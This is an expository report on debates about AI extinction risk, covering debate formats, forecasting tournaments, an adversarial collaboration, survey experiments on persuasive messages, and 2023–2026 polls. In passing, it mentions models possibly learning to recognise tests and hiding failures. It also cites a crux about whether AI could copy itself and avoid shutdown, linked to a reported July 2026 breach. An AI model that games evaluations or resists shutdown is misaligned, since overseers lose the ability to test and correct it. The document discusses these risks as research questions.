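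| Company interests | Internal documents show that executives don't believe their own warnings | Companies lobby for rules that hurt them more than their rivals |
| Normal technology | Labs automate most of their research and years pass with little effect outside | Whole industries reorganise around AI within two or three years |
| False alarms | Stronger models stop showing the failures that advocates expected | Predicted failures keep appearing in real use and getting worse |

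None of these findings would be conclusive. The number of hearings can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and models might stop showing failures because they have learned to recognise tests. Before seeing the results, the two sides would need to agree on how to handle such complications.

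## Formats for arguing with critics

Advocates and critics can argue in a journal, on a stage or in a series of private calls. The format affects how long each side has to think, whether anyone checks that they understand each other, and what outsiders can learn from the exchange. Since 2010 they have tried at least five formats, and in three of them the organisers measured how much people changed their views.

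### One article and 26 replies

Some journals publish a long "target article", invite critics to comment on it and let the author answer them. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* did this with a 2010 article on the singularity by David Chalmers, one of the best-known philosophers of mind. Chalmers thought academics had neglected an important idea, perhaps because it was speculative, and had left it to internet forums and popular books. The guest editor, Awret (2012), recalls in *Introduction* that the plan for the replies began at a party after a conference in Tucson. The journal invited replies from philosophers, AI researchers, biologists and science-fiction writers.

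Chalmers had set out the argument in steps:

1. There will be AI as intelligent as humans before long.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than humans will follow soon after.
3. If that happens, AI as far above humans as humans are above ants will follow soon after.

"Before long" meant within centuries, and "soon after" meant within decades or years. Each step had an exception for "defeaters", such as a disaster or a deliberate ban, that would stop intelligent systems from using their ability to design better ones.

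Because the steps were numbered, readers could see which one each critic disputed. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield rejected the first step because she thinks the brain is not a computer. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, doubted the second, because nothing guarantees that engineers can extend whatever method produces human-level AI. Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, attacked the third, arguing that greater intelligence may bring smaller and smaller gains in the ability to design machines.

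How far machines could improve depends heavily on Aleksander's point. If each generation of machines is 10% better at design than the one before, the machines are 6.7 times as good as the first designers after 20 generations (1.1²⁰). But if each improvement is only half the size of the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

The format's weakness is that commentators can write about whatever they like. Chalmers (2012), *The singularity*, replies to the 26 contributions but concentrates on those that engaged with the original article in detail, because others had taken the subject in different directions. Daniel Dennett, for example, argued with Chalmers about consciousness rather than the singularity. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that the laws of nature make an intelligence explosion inevitable, because only superintelligent machines could limit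 entropy as the universe contracts.

The exchange took two years, and nobody asked the contributors whether they had changed their minds. But it left a permanent record of who rejected which step and why. It also put the subject in an academic journal, which mattered because most of the discussion then took place outside universities.

### A vote in Toronto

The Munk Debates are public debates in Toronto where the audience votes on the motion before and after. On 22 June 2023, three weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark defended the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed it.

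The opening vote was 67% for the motion and 33% against, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post written soon afterwards. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3-point swing against the motion and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, although the implied closing vote was still 64% to 36% in favour of the motion. The technology blog Global Nerdy gave the swing as 4 points, possibly because of rounding.

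In a note a few days later, Munk Debates (2023) said that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. But the swing measures only the net change, because people who move in opposite directions cancel out. If 13% of the audience had turned against the motion and 10% in favour, the swing would still be 3 points, but 23% would have changed their minds.

Scoring by swing also favours the less popular side. Suppose one person in ten on each side switched at random. The motion would lose 6.7% of the audience and gain 3.3%, a swing of 3.4 points against it. LeCun and Mitchell's winning margin is about what this random switching would produce.

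Like the one-sentence statement, the motion gave no probability, so people with very different estimates of the risk could vote for it. Unless organisers match the ballots, the two votes may come from partly different groups of people.

At the Harvard book talk, Kestin and Soares avoided two of these problems by matching each person's answers and asking for a range of probabilities. Of the 89 people matched, 29 moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 didn't change. About half of the roughly 180 people who attended are missing from that comparison. Soares was also the speaker, so some people may have raised their estimates to be polite, even though the survey was anonymous.

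A debate can also change minds regardless of who argued better. One reader who commented on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, but moved towards Bengio because the reader already knew and accepted those points. The same reader admired LeCun for predicting that large language models would soon be obsolete. The leading systems still relied on them at the end of 2026, but the prediction can't be scored because "soon" doesn't specify a date.

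The debate's main achievement was to present the disagreement to a general audience. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, so neither side could easily dismiss the other as ignorant of the technology.

### Paying people to persuade

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other risks. They forecast dozens of outcomes and refined their answers over four stages, working in teams and writing down their reasons. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction.

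Paying for accuracy was difficult because nobody will know the answers to questions about 2100 for decades. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

These were the median forecasts at the end:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
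|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts in the first two rows are AI specialists, and those in the last two come from all the fields. The experts' estimate for AI is half the 6% that people often quote.

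The months of discussion had little effect on these numbers. The institute reported that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one said they had never had a productive argument in a comment thread where people reply days apart, and had wanted calls. Another, whose team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, said they often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the question by the time it came. According to one commenter, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left before the end.

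Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation. They suspect that participants looked for evidence of what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. They note in support that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long run. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

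The first of these findings may not reflect a mistake, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses humans should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. The second is harder to excuse, because the worried participants made a measurable mistake about other people.

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement has taken the risk from AI seriously for years, so some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may reflect who agreed to take part rather than expertise.

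Track records haven't settled the matter either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

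### Eight weeks on one question

In April and May 2023 the institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle or narrow their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the result. The result is relevant to a complaint Scott Alexander made about the tournament that July. He suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them.

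The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics first read a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually available by 2030, would change what someone believes about the risk by 2100. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent around an hour each on four.

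They also estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Persuasion explained little of that change. Six of the group's members lowered their estimates, but three of them said the reason was how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4. Even after eight weeks, every sceptic gave a lower figure than every member of the concerned group.

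The participants seem to have understood each other fairly well, and the researchers judged that both groups could summarise the opposing case. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics left an important point out of their summary of the concerned group's position. The concerned group had begun its own summary by saying that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, some of them unlikely.

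The cruxes turned out to be weak. In the researchers' example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and finds an event with a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and otherwise it will rise to 29.7%. The weighted average is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), so a good crux should change the estimate a lot, but the participant can't know in advance in which direction. At least half the participants in each group had a question as informative as this one, but the researchers rated such a question at only 5–10% of the value of asking an oracle whether the catastrophe will happen.

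One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years passed without one. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 came close to such a demonstration, so the institute could learn a lot by asking the same 22 people for their estimates again.

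Most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the sceptics' median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The concerned group gave 40%, so the sceptics expected much of the same trouble but spread over a longer period.

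The researchers traced this to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought first of the large mammals that died out when humans arrived on their continents. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with several steps. One reader thought they had little choice, since anyone predicting an unprecedented event has to argue against the historical record.

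One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is mainly because people expect trusted colleagues to react to new evidence. That is reasonable, but if everyone waits for everyone else, a group may respond late to evidence each member has already seen.

With only 22 people, all of them recruited because they disagreed, the study can't show how typical experts would respond. Its funder, Open Philanthropy, also recommended some of the concerned participants. The researchers became more cautious about the method, changing the subtitle from exploring its "potential and pitfalls" to exploring its "limits" in the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

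### Writing down what both sides accept

In July 2025 Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher at Anthropic, attended a two-day workshop with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology". The participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a list of what the two camps agreed on. Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan rewrote it until all of them accepted it.

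Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* came out that November. It relies on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

| Both sides accept | They still dispute |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives | Whether it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether a lab can build it without slow feedback from the real world |
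| AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much that reveals about real jobs |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived by then | Whether the failures will last about ten years or much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably follow human values | Whether other controls would be enough for strong AGI |
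| Today's AI should not control critical systems | Whether later systems could earn that trust |
| Companies should face audits and disclose their safety measures, and governments need their own experts | No dispute stated |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | No dispute stated |
| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether AI that improves itself would advance rapidly or get stuck |

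Some of this agreement is weaker than it looks. The first row depends partly on the definition of strong AGI, because any AI short of that still leaves some work that only humans can do. Several other points are only that something is "possible" or would not be surprising, so people can agree with them without committing to much.

The agreement was also temporary. "AI 2027" accepted the row about 2029 "only barely", since its team's median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later the team thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027. Both sides had also expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement that its models had found a new attack on modern encryption makes that look too cautious.

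The article is most useful on policy. A legislator who can't judge which camp is right can still see that both want independent audits, whistleblower protection and openness about what companies' newest systems can do. It is less useful for settling the argument. One reader asked what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, and the article contains no answer. The authors said they were working together on measurements that would show which future was approaching.

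### Matching the format to the purpose

An organiser who wants to change minds should start with people who are still undecided. At the Harvard talk, 60% of those who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did. Committed opponents barely changed their views after four months of paid persuasion or eight weeks of calls. It makes more sense to agree with them on a demonstration that would count as evidence, run it and ask for their estimates again.

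An adversarial collaboration is the best way to find out where people disagree, if they have the time. Both sides should read each other's best work, and each should approve the other's summary of its position before the forecasting starts. Participants in the 2023 collaboration differed mainly about the distant future, so organisers should ask about later dates from the start. A quicker option, borrowed from Chalmers, is to number the steps of the argument and ask each critic to put a probability on every one. This takes an afternoon and shows which step to focus on afterwards.

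A staged debate can show the public that serious people disagree, and a joint article can show officials what those people still agree should be done. If the organisers of a debate want a vote, they should ask the audience for probabilities instead of a yes or no, compare each person's answers before and after, and publish how many people moved in each direction. They should also ask again a month later to see whether the changes lasted.

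## Testing whether messages and messengers move the public

People left the Harvard book talk more worried about AI than when they arrived, but this doesn't show how much of the change the talk caused. To find out, a researcher would need to know how worried the same people would have been that evening if they had stayed home.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read either a message or something irrelevant, then ask everyone the same questions. Apart from chance differences, the two groups should be alike in age, politics, prior knowledge and anything else that might affect their answers, including things the researchers didn't think to measure. The second group's answers therefore show roughly how the first group would have answered without the message. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance can explain, the message probably caused the difference.

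In a made-up example, people put the chance of extinction from AI at 13% before reading an article about it and 20% afterwards, while a control group that read about gardening went from 13% to 17%. Without the control group, researchers would attribute the whole 7-point rise to the article, when only 3 points should be attributed to it because the control group rose 4 points without reading it.

People in a control group may report more fear of AI after a message about gardening because the first question started them thinking about something they had never considered. Some may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and tried to help, and others forget their first number and give a new one. The same things happen among people who see a message about AI, so researchers subtract the control group's change from theirs to estimate the message's effect.

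A control group doesn't make the participants representative of the public, though. If everyone who signs up already worries about AI, even a perfect experiment shows only how a message affects worried people.

### Studies without a control group

In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, ran ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch residents each. According to the group's *Paper Summary*, participants answered questions before and after reading an article or watching a video. These included a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking, a video of Elon Musk's "last warning" and articles from Vox and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

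Georgiadis asked people to list the events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, both before and after they saw an item about AI. The item counted as effective for anyone who added AI to their list or moved it up. Depending on the item, 26% to 64% of participants did so, and the average was 40%. But someone who has just watched a clip about AI will naturally think of AI when listing dangers, even if the clip hasn't persuaded them.

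The other measure, participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century, is harder to shift. It rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, but nobody knows how much of that rise a control group would also have shown.

Comparing the items is a little safer, because all ten surveys had the same flaw. If every item had worked equally well, chance would typically have spread the ten results over about 21 points. They spanned 38, so some items probably worked better than others. Videos beat articles by 4.8 points on average. However, the Dutch articles presumably went to Dutch participants, so some of the variation could reflect differences between countries.

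All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. One reader of *Paper Summary* warned that Prolific users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

The Harvard study had no control group either. The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median jumped from 50% to 70%, but mainly because participants chose from seven ranges and the middle person crossed from one range into the next. Kestin and Soares also split the results by how much people said they had already known:

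| Prior knowledge | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may have moved most because they had heard fewer of the arguments. The pattern could also arise because the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who found the talk eye-opening might have decided that they had known very little before it. The fall among experts is based on two people.

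Kestin and Soares compared two hypotheses: that people were more prone to raise their estimates than lower them, and that both were equally likely. They calculate that their data are 3,734 times as likely under the first as under the second. That rules out luck, but not politeness towards Soares, who spoke, or Kestin, who moderated the discussion. The audience was also far from typical, with a starting median of 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave on a similar question in 2023.

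In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards, these readers thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. The study had a control group but didn't use it for this result. The readers' answers about whether humans might lose control of AI, which is closer to what advocates fear, were inconclusive.

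The change in views on safety testing is doubtful because the questions before and after the reading were different. People may have given gloomier answers to the second set whatever they had read. The researchers had randomly assigned another 718 people to read neutral descriptions of AI and answer the same questions, so subtracting their change from the Doomsday group's would have solved the problem. Instead, the researchers used these 718 people to test whether describing AI in human terms, such as writing that it "thinks", affects opinions, and found that it made little difference.

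The weakest design is to ask people whether their views have changed, because most can tell which answer the question invites. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which about 100 people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then said they were more concerned.

### Arguments against a control

AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, found much smaller effects in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. It surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, both before and after reading one of eleven short arguments.

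In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3 points. If people had moved up or down at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 14.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. The survey introduced it, like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked ninth at raising respondents' estimates but third for how compelling they found it. One reader suggested that people had found it compelling as an argument about music. Campaigners who ask a focus group which message is most convincing could easily choose one that does little to change people's views about the risk.

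People also gave much lower estimates when they answered by choosing from buttons showing ranges, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem reasonable. With a slider, their estimates shifted more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice.

In the first round, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments in a later round, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, and 40 people is a very small sample. But people outside a survey usually hear counterarguments too, so tests that present warnings alone probably overstate the warnings' effect.

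With about 45 people per argument, the ranking is mostly noise. In this sample, the arguments that raised estimates most were about people misusing AI or failing to keep up with it, and arguments about AI as a rival species ranked lower.

A larger experiment did use random assignment. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports on an Oxford master's dissertation in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article most increased both perceived risk and support for a six-month pause in AI development. The share who rated the existential risk "extremely high" was 2% in the control group and 9% among those who read the frightening article.

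All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one, which described efforts to reduce the risk, increased it slightly more than the others, though chance could explain the differences. Johanna attributes its effect partly to participants' greater belief that regulation would work. That is plausible, but the study randomly assigned only the articles, not the beliefs and emotions participants reported. Someone who already trusted regulators would be more likely both to think regulation effective and to support it. The study also used only one article of each kind, so the results could depend on something other than tone. Johanna asks readers to be cautious, having tested "too many things without robust hypotheses".

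The extinction headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested against a control group also raised people's view of that risk, though only slightly.

### The same words under different names

To learn whether a speaker matters, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only the name, as Hovland and Weiss did in 1951. Most recent tests of warnings about AI change both the words and the name.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers. Field randomly assigned each of them an extract from Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary technology article in *Wired*. None of the extracts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the survey could have missed even a fairly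 large effect. Readers liked Russell's extract best, though they may have been responding to his reputation, his argument or his prose. The dial tests by Engagious also can't separate the effect of the speakers from that of the argument, because both changed together.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and included statements by well-known people without naming the speakers. Among voters, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, 44% with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man, and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. If half the participants had seen the names, comparing the two halves would have shown how much each name affected agreement.

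The closest thing to a proper test is about AI and the environment. In a 2025 paper from the IZA institute in Bonn, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in buildings, and two read that it could use as much electricity as a whole country. Each pair read nearly identical text, but one version credited a scientist or a scientific study and the other a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

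A text's content had a large effect on people's views, but its source had almost none. On a scale from −100 to 100, the favourable text raised ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 21 points, and the unfavourable text lowered them by 29. The unfavourable text lowered ratings by 28 points when it was attributed to a scientist and by 30 when it was attributed to the news. The source made a statistically significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, the appeal of a fridge with built-in AI, and with so many comparisons one such result could easily be due to chance.

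*Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Short messages about policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points. It made no difference whether a label credited a human expert or an AI model, even though most participants believed the label.

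These experiments suggest that a generic label such as "a scientist" or "an expert" adds little once people have read the argument. That finding may not apply to well-known people, who have reputations that a generic label lacks. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, won a Nobel Prize and left Google to speak freely, while Musk is disliked by many Democrats.

Large experiments that attribute the same extinction warning to different famous people are hard to find. A reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* proposed one using Hinton, Bengio and Musk, with LeCun for contrast. Until someone runs such an experiment, advocates who spend months recruiting a spokesperson have little direct evidence that that person's name makes their warning more persuasive.

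Advocates can still argue, as they did about Hawking, that a famous name gets people to read the warning at all. Survey experiments can't detect this benefit because they pay every participant to read.

### How long an article's effect lasts

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested real opinion articles on 3,571 members of the public, recruited through a website for paid online tasks. They randomly assigned each person to read either nothing or one of five articles, on subjects such as a flat tax, rail funding and climate change. Everyone answered questions on all five subjects straight away, and the researchers asked again after 10 and 30 days. They also tested four of the articles on 2,181 members of what they called the elite, including journalists, lawyers and congressional staff.

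To compare results across different scales, researchers often divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.5 means that the average reader scores higher than about 69% of the control group. The articles' average effect was 0.52 for the public and 0.28 for the elite, according to *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, which corrects several figures without changing the conclusions. Coppock and colleagues estimated the shifts at 10 to 20 percentage points. Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts.

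Yale University's *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018) reports that about half the gap between op-ed readers and the control group had closed after ten days, but that the remaining gap changed little between day 10 and day 30. This persistence makes it less likely that people were just trying to please the researchers, who had also added an unrelated experiment to the second survey to make it harder for people to repeat their earlier answers or guess the right ones. The researchers could still reach 69% of the public sample on day 30.

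The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, paid the participants. It employed two of the three authors and published 944 opinion articles in 2015, so it had an interest in a finding that such articles work. It had agreed in advance that the authors could publish whatever they found.

Because the articles were unaltered, the effect of the argument can't be separated from the effect of the author. The researchers accepted this in exchange for realism. Their estimate that an article costs between 50 cents and $3 for each mind it changes is less realistic, because it assumes that newspaper readers respond like people who have been handed an article and paid to answer questions about it. Coppock and colleagues describe a 2013 study that tested newspaper stories both in a laboratory and in ordinary life. The stories had large effects on some attitudes in the laboratory, but in ordinary life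 only one of 17 measures of knowledge and attitudes showed a significant effect.

### Knowing what experts think and agreeing with them

Advocates often tell the public how many experts are worried, hoping that people will worry too and support action. Researchers have studied this chain of effects most closely for climate change.

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Reading once that scientists agree raised people's estimates of that agreement by 0.55 standard deviations. It raised their own belief in the fact by only 0.12 standard deviations, which would move the average person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile of the control group.

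*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) covered 10,527 people. Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change had an effect of 0.47 on their perceptions of that agreement, but only 0.06 to 0.10 on their own beliefs, and it had no direct effect on their support for public action. Adding that most scientists also call climate change a crisis made no further difference.

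The environmental messages about AI followed a similar pattern:

| Message | What it stated | Related belief | Support for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists agree, 43 experiments | 0.55 | 0.12 | Not combined |
| Scientists agree on climate change, 27 countries | 0.47 | 0.06–0.10 | No direct effect |
| AI uses a lot of electricity (Brodeur and colleagues) | AI's effect on the environment: −29 points | AI's effect on humanity: −11 points | Stricter regulation: +5 points |

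The first two rows are in standard deviations and the third is in points on a 200-point scale, so figures can be compared only within each row.

The third row also offers some support for Lichtenberg's view that anger about data centres helped Coxon's warning to spread. Reading a text about electricity made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity as a whole. That pessimism isn't the same as fear of extinction, but people evidently connect complaints about data centres with worries about humanity's future more closely than logic requires.

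Policy views may move so little because some people resent the pressure to agree, and this resentment, which psychologists call reactance, cancels part of a message's effect. Rode et al. (2022) point out that an earlier climate study found that reactance reduced support for policies but did not establish the message's total effect. A message can annoy some readers and still increase support overall. When Rode et al. looked at experiments together, they found no evidence that such messages backfire.

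A simpler explanation is that people can accept a fact and still disagree about what to do. The opinion articles moved policy views because they argued for particular policies. The favourable text about AI and buildings also increased support for subsidising AI in heating and cooling systems by 15 points, probably because both the text and the subsidy were about AI in buildings. Advocates who want independent audits of AI models should therefore argue for audits, because arguing only that AI is dangerous may have much less effect on support for them.

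Consensus messages also require experts to agree. At least 97% of climate scientists agree on the cause of warming, but AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of extinction, and telling people about that disagreement may reassure them. The argument from expert opinion did worst of all in the AI Impacts survey, though this is weaker evidence against campaigns built on eminent names than it seems. As readers pointed out, the text gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction, while participants had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Anyone above 5% who trusted the experts should have lowered their estimate.

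### What to expect from one message

A single warning about AI will probably move the average reader's general view of the danger by 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, or raise their stated probability of catastrophe by a few points. The op-ed experiment suggests that about half of this effect will disappear within ten days and that the rest can last at least a month. A detailed case for a specific policy can have a larger effect, at least among people who haven't thought much about it. These figures apply to people who read the whole message and hear no reply. They don't cover the effect of seeing the same warning every week for a year, which may matter more and which no one-off experiment can measure.

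The estimate is rough because it combines a few AI studies with evidence on climate change, vaccines and rail funding. Trippenbach and colleagues ranked messages against each other without a control group that saw no message, so their results can't help refine the estimate.

Small effects need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% cut-off, each of two groups needs about 15.7 ÷ d² people:

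- For d = 0.5, a good opinion article: 63 people.
- For d = 0.2, the effect that Brodeur and colleagues planned for: about 393 (their own figure was 394).
- For d = 0.1, a plausible effect on general beliefs: 1,570.

With about 22 people per group, Field's study could reliably detect only effects above roughly 0.8, although measuring the same people before and after makes smaller effects somewhat easier to detect.

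### A better test

The one-sentence statement on extinction is well suited to testing whether a famous name makes a message more persuasive. Hundreds of people signed it, so researchers can truthfully attribute it to any of them.

Chance could divide participants into five groups:

1. A passage of similar length on an unrelated subject.
2. The sentence with no name.
3. The sentence with Hinton's name.
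4. The sentence with Sam Altman's name.
5. The sentence with Hinton's name, followed by a reply from LeCun.

Comparing groups 1 and 2 shows the effect of the message alone. Comparing 2 with 3 and 4 shows how much each name adds, and whether a scientist who left the industry is more persuasive than an executive who profits from it. Comparing 3 and 5 shows how much of the effect remains after a reply.

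The passage for group 1 should be as absorbing as the warning. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tested an AI tool that makes distant policy risks feel personal, is a good example. Its control group used the same tool to imagine meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours, so the novelty of the tool couldn't explain the result.

If a name adds 0.1 standard deviations, detecting the effect takes 1,570 people in each of five groups, or 7,850 in total. To still have that many after a month, the researcher would have to start with about 11,400, assuming the 69% response rate from the op-ed study. If half the effect has faded by then, detecting the rest takes four times as many people. Asking the main questions a week or more beforehand and adjusting for people's earlier answers is a cheaper way to gain precision. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.7, this roughly halves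 the number of people needed.

The survey should ask separately what people think AI experts believe, what they believe themselves, which policies they support and where AI ranks among their concerns. Half the participants could type a probability and half could choose from ranges, to check whether the result depends on the format. Giving everyone a small bonus and letting them donate some of it to a group working on AI safety would also help, because people are less likely to give away money just to be polite than to tick a box.

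Researchers should publish their plan beforehand, including the subgroups they intend to compare. Party matters most, because opposite reactions from Republicans and Democrats to the same name could cancel out in the average.

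## Reading the polls from 2023 to 2026

Survey experiments measure how one message affects the people who read it. People use national polls to judge whether years of warnings have changed public opinion, and the polls seem to show clearly that they have. In October 2025, a Yahoo/YouGov poll found that 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to end humanity. A poll for *Politico* in mid-September 2026 gave 63%, and at the end of that month Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 73%.

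The pollsters asked different questions, so their results would probably have differed even if they had polled the same people on the same day. The ten-point increases from one figure to the next therefore don't necessarily show that fear was growing.

### Likely, risky or worrying

| Poll | Date | Answer about AI ending humanity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | It is likely | 53% |
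| *Politico* | September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

Someone who puts the chance that AI will end humanity at 5% would not call it likely. They might call it a moderate risk, since few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, and they might well be very concerned. Their answers would raise the second and third figures but not the first, even though their view had not changed.

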